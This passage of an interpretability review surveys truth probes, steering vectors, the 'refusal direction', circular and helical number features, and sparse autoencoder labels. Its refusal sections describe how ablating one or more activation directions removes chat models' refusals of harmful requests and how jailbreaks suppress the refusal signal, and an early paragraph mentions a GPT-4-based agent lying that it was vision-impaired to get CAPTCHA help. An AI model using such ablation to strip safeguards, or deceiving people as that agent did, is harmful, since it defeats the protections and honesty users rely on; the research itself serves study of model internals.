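In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give one reason a model might learn a truth direction. They trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which helped it predict the rest of the text. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models. This supports the view that truth directions can arise from useful computation, though here the computation is useful for predicting whether the next statement will be true or false.

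The accuracies of truth probes still hold, but researchers have to narrow the claim "LLaMA-2-13B linearly encodes truth" to particular layers and kinds of statement. Researchers can also measure different things under the same feature name. Lee and colleagues give the example of "gender", which meant pairs like "king" and "queen" in one study and bias in sentences about nurses in another.

Saying that a model believes a statement is a much stronger claim. To support it, a probe would have to work across negations and rewordings, distinguish what is true from what people commonly say, and track something the model uses to generate text. It would also have to work when the model itself makes a false statement. Marks and Tegmark introduce their research with a GPT-4-based agent that told a person it was vision-impaired to get help with a CAPTCHA, but their datasets contain statements given to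 the model, not lies it tells to achieve something.

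## Steering vectors and claims about a single direction

Unlike probes, steering experiments seem to provide evidence that a model uses a representation. Researchers add a vector *v* to the activations, a behaviour *B* becomes more frequent, and they conclude that *v* is the model's representation of *B*. This conclusion depends on several claims besides the measured change in frequency, and each can be false even if the others are true.

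| Claim | How it can be false |
|---|---|
| The vector carries *B* itself | It carries something that leads to *B*, as a sense of danger might lead to refusal |
| No other vector does the same | Vectors that point elsewhere have the same effect |
| The vector's length only sets the strength of *B* | At another length, the vector produces a different behaviour |
| The model produces *B* this way when nobody intervenes | The vector acts through a part of the model that is normally inactive |

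### The refusal direction

Refusal is the best-studied case. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) investigates the internal cause of this behavior in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, removing one direction from the activations led to far fewer refusals of harmful requests, and adding the same direction made the model refuse harmless ones.

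Many steering experiments only add a vector. Removing a direction is a harder test, because there is little to remove if ordinary activations barely extend along it. In the one model measured, activations for harmful requests had a much higher cosine similarity with the refusal direction than activations for harmless ones.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" is described by its researchers as an existence proof, and they selected each model's direction from many candidates by how well it worked. The paper shows that a direction controlling refusal exists, which is weaker than showing that only one does. The researchers also say that the direction's meaning is unclear and that it could represent "harm" or "danger". In an example that fits this reading, Gemma 7B with the vector added declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.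 However, a model may have learned to give such reasons whenever it refuses, so a vector for refusal alone could produce the same answer.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that the study used one estimate as two different mathematical objects. The vector's length mattered when the researchers added it, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) would have been different interventions. When they removed it, only the line through it mattered, and that line is the same for (3, 4), (6, 8) and (−3, −4). Yao and colleagues accept both results but argue that the combined conclusion is stronger than either one supports. A line has no length or sign, so the removal result can't show that more of the vector means more refusal. The addition result concerns a particular vector, but it doesn't show that the vector's line is the only route to refusal.

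### Other directions that work

Suppose a model refuses whenever the first of three numbers in an activation is above 2, and a request produces (1, 4, 0). Adding (2, 0, 0) causes a refusal, but so does adding (2, 5, 0) or (2, 0, −7). The last two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, but both work because later layers respond only to the first number, which each vector raises by 2.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for alternative refusal directions by optimising vectors for their effect on refusal. They found cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every sum of its basis vectors with weights of zero or more. If the basis vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them, which includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (−1, 0). The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions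 in all the models they tested, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

A cone is still compatible with a single mechanism. In the example above, adding any vector with a large enough first coordinate causes a refusal, and those vectors fill half the space. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that act independently. They found that being perpendicular wasn't enough, because removing one of two perpendicular directions also weakened the other in later layers. The layers in between are nonlinear and mix the two.

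They then trained directions to meet a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to meeting it and still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on several of them together had a larger effect than intervening on one. This is good evidence that a single direction isn't the whole mechanism. It doesn't show how many mechanisms there are because, as the researchers acknowledge, they optimised every direction towards the same target outputs.

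A follow-up paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), computed difference-of-means directions for 11 categories of request that gave the model different reasons to refuse. Some requests were harmful, while others were incomplete, asked for something the model can't do, or assumed that it has a human body. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The main difference was in how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details.

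The cosines are weaker evidence than they look. For ten of the 11 categories, the researchers subtracted an average taken from the same pool of harmless requests. If the averages for two categories and the harmless requests are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two refusal directions are the sides that start at the harmless average, so they meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5. Typical values of 0.4 to 0.6 are therefore about what two unrelated categories would produce. Using the same harmless pool might also explain part of the shared effect, because adding either vector moves the activation away from the average for requests the model answers.

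The removal experiments separate the categories better. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for harmful requests, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety, so those refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction. They also decomposed the activations with SAEs and found a core of dictionary entries common to many kinds of refusal, and others specific to a style or subject. A refusal rate measures only whether the model refused, so steering can look one-dimensional even if the underlying structure has more dimensions.

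### What the vector contains

The word "refusal" covers several things that researchers can separate. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and co-authors found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens that follow it. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. A vector that captured both signals would still change how often the model refuses.

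The estimated direction also depends on the method. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines a different kind of refusal, in which Qwen3-1.7B declines to answer a factual question instead of making something up. A probe trained to distinguish these refusals from wrong answers gave a direction associated with the words that open a refusal. The difference of means gave another direction, which also reflected the question's topic and whether it concerned recent events. Researchers could call either one "the refusal direction" for this task.

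Refusal may be concentrated in so few directions because the training examples are repetitive. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced the refusal direction in a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 to the training signal from the first token of each refusal. Refusals in training data often begin the same way, so they push the activations in similar directions. More varied openings spread the changes over more directions and made refusal harder to disrupt. A model with different refusal training might therefore not have the same low-dimensional structure.

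Refusal directions can also differ between languages. Earlier researchers had reported that they were roughly parallel across languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found this for Belarusian and English but not for Bashkir, Tajik or Yoruba. At layer 30, the cosine between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01. But the Bashkir signal peaked around layers 35 to 40, so a researcher who looked only at layer 30 could have concluded that the model had hardly any refusal signal for Bashkir.

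These results leave the original measurements intact and change what they support.

| Claim about the 13 models | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the direction increases refusal, and removing it reduces refusal | Stands | These are counts of outputs for the tested requests, layers and vector lengths |
| A single direction mediates refusal | Narrowed | One direction is enough to change most refusals of harmful requests, but other directions also work, and other kinds of refusal partly survive its removal |
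| The direction is the model's concept of refusal | Withdrawn | The results also fit harm, danger or a habitual opening phrase; Arditi and colleagues never claimed more than the effect |

### One vector for four tasks

In the refusal results, many vectors have the same effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reports that a single vector can have several effects. Working with widely used language models, Hewitt used gradient descent to learn a vector that steers for a different task, and only that task, at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is to write text that another language model classifies as negative in sentiment.

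In a second experiment, Hewitt learned two vectors that each steer for their own task. Their sum steers for a third, unrelated task.

Hewitt presents the first result as a counterexample to Olah's condition that a stronger feature is a longer arrow in the same direction, and the second as a counterexample to the condition that features combine by addition. Both results are less mysterious than they sound, because the layers after the intervention aren't linear. Let *s* be the strength of the added vector, and let three ReLU neurons contribute to the output as follows:

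ReLU(*s* − 1) − 2 × ReLU(*s* − 2) + ReLU(*s* − 3)

This is 1 when *s* is 2, and 0 when *s* is 1, 3, 4 or more. Other neurons could respond only around *s* = 5, and so on, with a different behaviour for each range. Three more neurons can reproduce the second result, with *v*₁ = (1, 0), *v*₂ = (0, 1) and one neuron for each task:

| Added vector | Task 1: ReLU(*h*₁ − *h*₂) | Task 2: ReLU(*h*₂ − *h*₁) | Task 3: ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1) |
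|---|---|---|---|
| *v*₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *v*₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *v*₁ + *v*₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The examples show how such results could arise, but they don't establish how Hewitt's vectors work. Olah's conditions describe how a model writes features into an activation, while Hewitt's experiments test how later layers respond to an added vector. In the table, the activations still add up as Olah requires, and only the response is nonlinear. A model could therefore satisfy both conditions on ordinary text and still behave as Hewitt found.

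Hewitt's result, though, severely weakens the inference from steering to representation. If steering for a task were enough to show that a vector represents that task, Hewitt's first vector would represent four different tasks.

Hewitt rejects the objection that a difference of means is more natural because it comes from the model's own activations, while gradient descent can find vectors unlike anything the model uses. Vectors learned by gradient descent tend to steer better, and an average of activations can also be unlike anything the model uses. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is (0, 0), even if the model never produces an activation near zero. Hewitt invites anyone who relies on naturalness to define it in a way that excludes the counterexamples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

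One possible standard requires that ordinary activations extend about as far along the vector as steering pushes them, and that removing this component makes the behaviour less frequent. The refusal direction meets this standard fairly well. The standard would rule out a vector that has an effect only at lengths ordinary activations never reach. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly, but advises researchers to test every intervention thoroughly instead of assuming linearity.

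### Effects through a dormant pathway

A vector that passes these tests can still be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how an intervention along one direction can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for French text and −1 for English, but later layers don't use it. The second determines the output, but it is 0 for both languages. A researcher chooses the direction *v* = (0.71, 0.71), which weights both numbers equally, and replaces the English activation's projection onto *v* with the French activation's projection. The projection rises from −0.71 to 0.71, which adds (1, 1) to the English activation.

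| Run | Activation | Number that sets the output |
|---|---|---|
| English text | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| French text | (1, 0) | 0 |
| English text with the French projection onto *v* | (0, 1) | 1 |
| English text with the whole French activation | (1, 0) | 0 |

The projection onto *v* separates the two languages perfectly, and changing it changes the output. A researcher could conclude that the model uses the language information along *v*, although the language never affects the output in an ordinary run. The removal test also fails, because removing the projection onto *v* from the French activation leaves (0.5, −0.5), which changes the second number too. The problem is visible in the last row, where swapping the whole activation has no effect.

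Makelov and co-authors reported a case of this in GPT-2 small, on the Mary-and-John task, and connected the effect to methods that edit facts in a model. In the same task, they also found a direction that agreed with what researchers already knew about the circuit, and they didn't reject interventions on directions altogether.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since intuitive and desirable explanations could also meet it. They attributed the reported cases to how Makelov and co-authors had trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups disagree about how to recognise an illusion and how often one occurs in practice. The two-number example remains possible whichever group is right, so researchers who report a direction should also swap the whole activation and check that the two results agree. If the results differ, redundancy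 could be the reason, as with the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, so researchers should run more tests before withdrawing the claim.

### How far a steering effect extends

Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, observes that the same vector for the same concept can also work on one sample and fail on the next. To explain this, Gao proposes replacing the single global direction with a central axis surrounded by sectors that are more or less sensitive to steering. An average success rate hides this variation. A vector that works on 70% of prompts may have a moderate effect on every prompt, or a strong effect on some and none on the rest.

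Researchers can partly predict when steering will fail. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared the activation differences, one per training example, that are averaged to make a steering vector. Steering worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions and when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated. If two examples give the differences (1, 1) and (1, −1), their average is (1, 0), which matches neither. An average can be computed from any set of examples, so researchers need to report how closely the individual differences agree with it.

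The choice of output measure can matter as much as the choice of prompts. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of extracting a vector and steered four open models while the models either answered questionnaires about risk or performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed the models' self-reports were largely separate from those that changed their behaviour. Testing a "risk-taking vector" only on questionnaires would therefore provide evidence about self-description but little about behaviour.

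Another way to check a vector's meaning is to compare it with an SAE's dictionary. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* did this for 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B. If the vectors encoded the concepts, their decompositions should have contained the matching dictionary entries. The top 20 entries included the right one in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. But the test assumes that the dictionary has a correctly labelled entry for each concept, so the recovery rate alone doesn't show whether the failure lies in the steering vectors, the dictionary or the labels. The result does rule out using successful steering as a substitute for the comparison.

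Adding a fixed vector may also be the wrong kind of intervention. In the earlier compass example, turning east into north moves (1, 0) to (0, 1), which requires adding (−1, 1). The same quarter turn takes north to west, from (0, 1) to (−1, 0), and requires adding (−1, −1). No fixed vector does both, so a method that turns every heading by 90 degrees has to calculate a different change for each activation.

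Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curveball Steering* that the right direction to steer isn't always linear. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes an attempt to reproduce similar research from the interpretability company Goodfire, in which researchers steer along the curved surfaces that activations form. If such a method works where a fixed vector fails, the failure no longer suggests that the model lacks the concept. But success doesn't prove that the model itself uses the curve. A more flexible intervention can produce more of the effect by itself, as Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps did, so it needs the same checks on untrained models and unfamiliar inputs.

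## Features shaped as circles and curves

When a feature is a direction, a single number describes it. When a feature is a shape, the activation also carries a position on the shape. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write this as

*h* = *ρ*₁*v*₁ + *ρ*₂*v*₂ + *ρ*₃*v*₃ + …

Each *ρ* is the strength of a feature, and each *v* is a unit vector that gives the feature's value. For "Arabic script", *v* is the same on every text, as in the usual definition of a linear feature. For "day of the week", *v* is different for each day, but all of these vectors lie within a small subspace. Olah's two conditions, addition and scaling, still hold, and the only assumption dropped is that each feature has a single direction.

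### A test for two-dimensional features

Two one-dimensional features can together fill a plane, so activations that fill a plane don't prove that a feature is two-dimensional. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if rotating the axes can split it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or that don't occur together, as dog breeds might not. Four equally common seasons at the corners of a square are reducible, because axes along the square's sides split them into two independent yes-or-no features. Seven equally common days on a circle can't be split into independent parts, because seven is prime.

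Real activations rarely meet such definitions exactly, so the researchers measured how close each candidate came. They grouped the entries of GPT-2 dictionaries into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity and ranked the clusters. The clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, which they had already seen form circles in plots, came 9th, 28th and 15th.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

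| Model | Weekday questions right | Month questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so a circle's presence doesn't show that a model can calculate with it. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation at the day or month token to another point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping the whole activation. When they tried points on and off the circle in Mistral, the model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

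### Seven days on a circle

Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) on a circle and each later day is a seventh of a turn further round. Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43). An SAE can represent the days with seven directions, one pointing at each day. Each day's projection onto its neighbours' directions is 0.62, so an encoder that sets projections up to 0.62 to zero activates exactly one entry per day. As with the eight compass entries earlier, all seven labels are correct, and the SAE reproduces every activation.

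"Three days after" is a rotation by three sevenths of a turn, which sends (*x*, *y*) to

(−0.90*x* − 0.43*y*, 0.43*x* − 0.90*y*)

Applying this to Friday gives (1, 0), which is Monday. The same formula works for every day, but no dictionary entry contains it. Someone who had only the entries would need a separate rule for each combination of day and offset, which makes 49 rules for offsets of one to seven days.

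Small networks trained only on modular addition calculate with rotations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B instead adds the two inputs as ordinary numbers and then converts the sum back into a day or month. If Monday is 1, "three days after Friday" becomes 5 + 3 = 8, which converts back to Monday.

The best evidence that the model adds months as ordinary numbers, rather than rotating a twelve-month circle, comes from swapping activations between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues patched part of the layer 18 activation from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14 (6 + 8), or sometimes 114, and never a month. Counting answers with an extra hundred as correct, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases. It also kept 3 and 15 apart, although both correspond to March and rotation would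 have merged them. The model combines the two inputs around layer 18, but a circle for the answer becomes reliably readable only in layers 22 to 25.

The points between the days may not represent anything either. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday, and took this as evidence that the circle represents continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, like "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day's activation halfway towards its neighbour changed the model's prediction of a train's time by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same length outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

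Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. The four claims below are easy to confuse, but evidence for one doesn't establish the next.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| This dictionary entry means "Friday" | True in the worked example, and testable for any real SAE |
| The weekdays lie on a circle | True of the average activations in several models |
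| Every point on the circle is a moment in the week | Unsupported; the arcs between days seem to be empty |
| The model finds the answer by rotating the circle | True in the worked example, false for Llama-3.1-8B |

The intervention results of Engels and colleagues still hold, because they show that the circle encodes which day it is. Their claim that models use these circles to solve the problem is narrower than it looked, at least for Llama. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only addition questions, so Mistral may work differently. If the weekdays are seven states, seven dictionary entries describe them better than a continuous circle does. The same may not be true of colours or temperatures, which vary continuously.

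### Numbers on a helix

Llama still uses circles when it adds, but these circles represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They describe the activation for a number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this combination of a line and four circles a generalised helix.

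Circles suit addition because angles add. For example, to compute 27 + 35 on the circle with period 10, 27 is 0.7 of a turn past zero and 35 is 0.5 of a turn. They add to 1.2 turns, ending at 0.2, so the last digit is 2. On the circle with period 100, 0.27 and 0.35 of a turn add to 0.62, which gives the rough size of the answer. The circles with shorter periods sharpen the last digit, which would be hard to read from the period-100 circle alone.

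To test the description, the researchers ran a problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with a reconstruction of the right number's activation. The table shows how much this raised the correct answer's logit in GPT-J, at the best layer. The third column uses the nine directions along which the activations vary most.

| Task | Whole activation | Nine principal components | Helix |
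|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

The helix preserves most of what GPT-J needs for addition and subtraction, but less of what it needs for multiplication and division. The claim that GPT-J adds with a helix is therefore better supported than the broader claim that it represents numbers as a helix. The circles without the line scored 6.83 on addition, so the line contributes little to that task.

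### Counting characters in a line

A linear probe can read a quantity almost perfectly even if the model stores it on a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the number of characters so far in the line with an *R*² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions.

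A linear probe can read a number exactly from activations that lie on a curve. On a spiral staircase, for example, you can work out a step's number from its height alone. But adding the probe's direction to an activation would move it off the curve, just as moving straight up from one step would take you off the staircase, because the next step is also further round.

The curve helps the model compare the count with the width of the line. If each were a length along a single direction, their product would keep growing as the line got longer and wouldn't peak near the end. Now suppose that each character advances the position by 2 degrees around a circle. A count *c* is at angle 2*c* and a width *w* at angle 2*w*. If an attention head turns the widths back by 10 degrees, the product of the two vectors is

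cos(2*w* − 10° − 2*c*)

This is largest when *w* − *c* = 5, so the head responds most when five characters remain, whatever the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real, more complicated curve. In the residual stream, the cosine between the probe directions for count and width was at most about 0.25. Inside one such head, it was close to 1 when the width was slightly larger than the count. One of these heads alone would respond similarly to 5 and to 17 remaining characters, so several heads use different offsets.

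The researchers also replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with its average for a different count, and this changed whether the model broke the line. The curve is therefore part of the computation, at least on the prompts they tested.

Ten dictionary entries, each active over a range of counts, reproduce the curve well. Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions valid, but say that using only the entries adds a "complexity tax", because it turns one simple movement into many interactions. The team still needed the entries to find the curve. It had started with one-dimensional probes and made little progress, partly because it didn't yet know which quantities to look for.

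Fitting a shape to a model's activations does not by itself establish that the model uses that shape. In another line-breaking experiment, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that an idealised helix fitted a base model's activations poorly over counts from 20 to 300, with an *R*² of 0.18. Removing the helix's dimensions had an effect mainly on wider lines.

### How SAEs divide a curve

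An SAE that represents the weekday circle with seven entries, one per day, has perfect labels but hides the circle. Two entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are enough if the SAE's constant is (−1, −1). Monday then has the strengths 2 and 1, and Friday has 0.10 and 0.57. Both entries are active on every day, so neither has a sensible label, but together they preserve the circle in the most compact way.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested which of these happens in practice. They trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many entries it took to reconstruct the shapes formed by concepts such as weekdays, colours and years. The SAEs used many more entries than the shapes have dimensions, and the entries partly duplicated one another. For years, some entries were active only for years ending in a particular digit,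 while others carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues think this helps explain why dictionaries differ between training runs and why steering with a single entry often fails.

Their results also complicate the search for new shapes. Engels and colleagues had clustered entries by the cosine similarity of their directions, and were unsure why they found so few interpretable shapes. The two entries in the dictionary above have a cosine similarity of 0, so this method would not group them. Bhalla and colleagues found that cosine similarity failed to group the entries for weekdays, colours and temperatures, while measures of which entries are active together worked much better. The comparison was small, with three entries for each shape.

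### Distance along a curve

Modell and colleagues give conditions under which length along a feature's curve is proportional to distance in the concept it represents. Suppose each value of the concept has its own vector of length one, and the cosine between the vectors for two nearby values a distance *d* apart is about 1 − *κd*², for some constant *κ*. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine, which here is about 2*κd*², so the vectors are about √(2*κ*) × *d* apart. Each small step along the curve is therefore proportional to the matching step in the concept, which makes the total lengths proportional too.

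This holds only along the curve. Vectors far apart on a bent curve can have almost any cosine. In Claude, the cosine between the vectors for two character counts falls below zero and then rises again as the difference between the counts grows.

The theory fit dates fairly well in an OpenAI text-embedding model, where distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with distance in the calendar. In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order but unevenly spaced. Modell and colleagues then tried the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, 1990 to 1999 is almost five times as long as 1900 to 1909. The model may represent recent years in more detail, but the researchers chose the scale after calendar years had failed, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

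### Encoding by magnitude

Circles, helices and the character-count curve all lie inside linear subspaces. They are counterexamples to the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but they are compatible with Olah's two conditions for linearity, which a counterexample to linearity itself would have to violate. Engels and colleagues say that their circles are linear in this sense.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a non-linear representation in small GRUs trained to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. A GRU is a network that reads one token at a time and keeps a single running vector. The smallest GRUs stored each token's position in the length of its vector, so the sequence was layered like an onion.

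Suppose token A is (1, 0), token B is (0, 1), and the network multiplies the second token by 0.1 before adding it to the first:

| Sequence | Stored vector |
|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) |

These four points lie on a straight line, in the order shown. The second token alternates between A and B along the line, so no linear probe can read it. The network recovers it by outputting the first token, subtracting it, and then finding the second token in what remains. The tokens' contributions still add, but a feature's scale no longer represents its intensity. Multiplying "B in second place" by ten gives "B in first place", a different feature.

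To test three explanations, Csordás and colleagues used each one to replace stored tokens with others, then checked whether the network repeated the edited sequence. The table shows the percentage of successes.

| Size of the vector | A subspace for each position | A subspace for each pair of neighbours | Position by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
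| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

Even a non-linear probe failed on the networks of size 64 when it had to read the whole sequence at once. The magnitude edit also worked on the largest networks, although they have a linear subspace for each position, so more than one explanation fits these networks too. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is false for the smallest networks. This work does not show that transformers use onion representations, and the method suits only tasks where the network retrieves items in a fixed order.

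### Earlier claims about time, place and number

Before these studies, researchers had reported using linear probes to read many quantities from language models. Lee and colleagues list the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books as quantities that LLaMA-2 and Pythia represent linearly.

| Earlier claim | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes can read dates, coordinates and numbers | Stands | A probe can read a curve as well as a line |
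| A model that passes this test stores years along a straight line | Withdrawn | The test can't distinguish a line from a curve, and GPT-2 small uses a curve |
| Numbers have a direction for size | Narrowed | GPT-J has one for numbers below 100, but addition relies mostly on circles |
| Latitude and longitude are two separate directions | Stands for now | No result here contradicts it, but accurate probes would also fit a curved map |

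Weekdays and months need at least two dimensions, but Gupta and colleagues found that clock times in Llama-3.1-8B vary mainly along one direction, almost perpendicular to the weekday circle. Steering from "late" to "early" outside that circle also changed the predicted hour. It is therefore reasonable to claim that the model represents earlier and later in the day along one direction, even though the clock is a cycle.

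Longitude is a cycle too. Fiji and Samoa are about 10 degrees apart but on opposite sides of the 180-degree line, so a probe trained on ordinary longitudes has to place them at opposite ends of its scale to be correct. If a probe is accurate elsewhere but places both near the middle, the model may store longitude as a circle. This error could easily go unnoticed if accuracy is averaged over cities around the world.

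## Feature labels from sparse autoencoders

Researchers label the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only after training it. A label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" may describe something in the model, or only one of many ways to divide up the model's activations. Researchers can test this by changing the dictionary while keeping the same model.

### What the training objective assumes

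In full, the encoder's strengths *f*ᵢ and the decoder's reconstruction *ĥ* of an activation *h* are

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ)

*ĥ* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Training adjusts the vectors *e* and *d* and the constants to minimise, on average over many activations,

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. A larger *λ* gives fewer active entries and a larger error. The directions *d* all have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

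| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Encoder | A flat boundary separates activations with the concept from those without it |
| Decoder | Concepts combine by addition, each along its own fixed direction |
| Penalty | Few concepts are present at once, so the description with the least total strength is the right one |
| Labelling | Each entry has one meaning, which its most active examples reveal |

The formula does not include the last assumption. The loss rewards an entry for helping to reconstruct activations with few active entries, whether or not that entry means anything. Researchers hope that sparse descriptions will also be meaningful.

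SAEs differ in the rule that determines which entries are active, and the rule affects which concepts they can find. Suppose three concepts lie along one direction, at 1, 2 and 3. A ReLU entry is active on everything to one side of a boundary, so an entry that is active at 2 is also active at 1 or 3 and can't isolate the middle concept. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines what several SAE designs assume and introduces SpaDE, which compares the activation with learned example points.

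| Design | Active entries | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Those with a reading above zero | Separable by a flat boundary |
| JumpReLU | Those with a reading above a learned threshold | Separable by a flat boundary |
| TopK | The *k* with the highest readings | Separable by angle, all with the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Those whose example points are nearest | Separable by distance |

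They tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, using the F1 score, which combines the share of an entry's activations that are correct with the share of the concept's cases that activate it. ReLU and JumpReLU entries reached 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the others, but scored at most 0.5 on a cluster that no flat boundary could separate. SpaDE scored 1 on both. In another test, on clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

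The pattern continued in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where ReLU and JumpReLU entries matched some parts of speech poorly and the best SpaDE entries matched them perfectly. But Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to handle the same two difficulties they tested. It can also split one concept into needless pieces, and they don't recommend it for every purpose. A researcher who switches SAE designs on the same model may find concepts that the first SAE missed and lose some that it found.

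### Changing only the random seed

An SAE's weights start out random, so the simplest test is to retrain it from a different random start. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 entries, on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired each entry in one SAE with an entry in the other to maximize overall similarity. They counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

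SAEs trained on the same Pythia layer with different seeds shared only 42% of their entries. SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Adding more seeds only slowly increased the share of entries with a match. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, a typical one had about 11,000 entries (35%) with no counterpart in any of the other eight.

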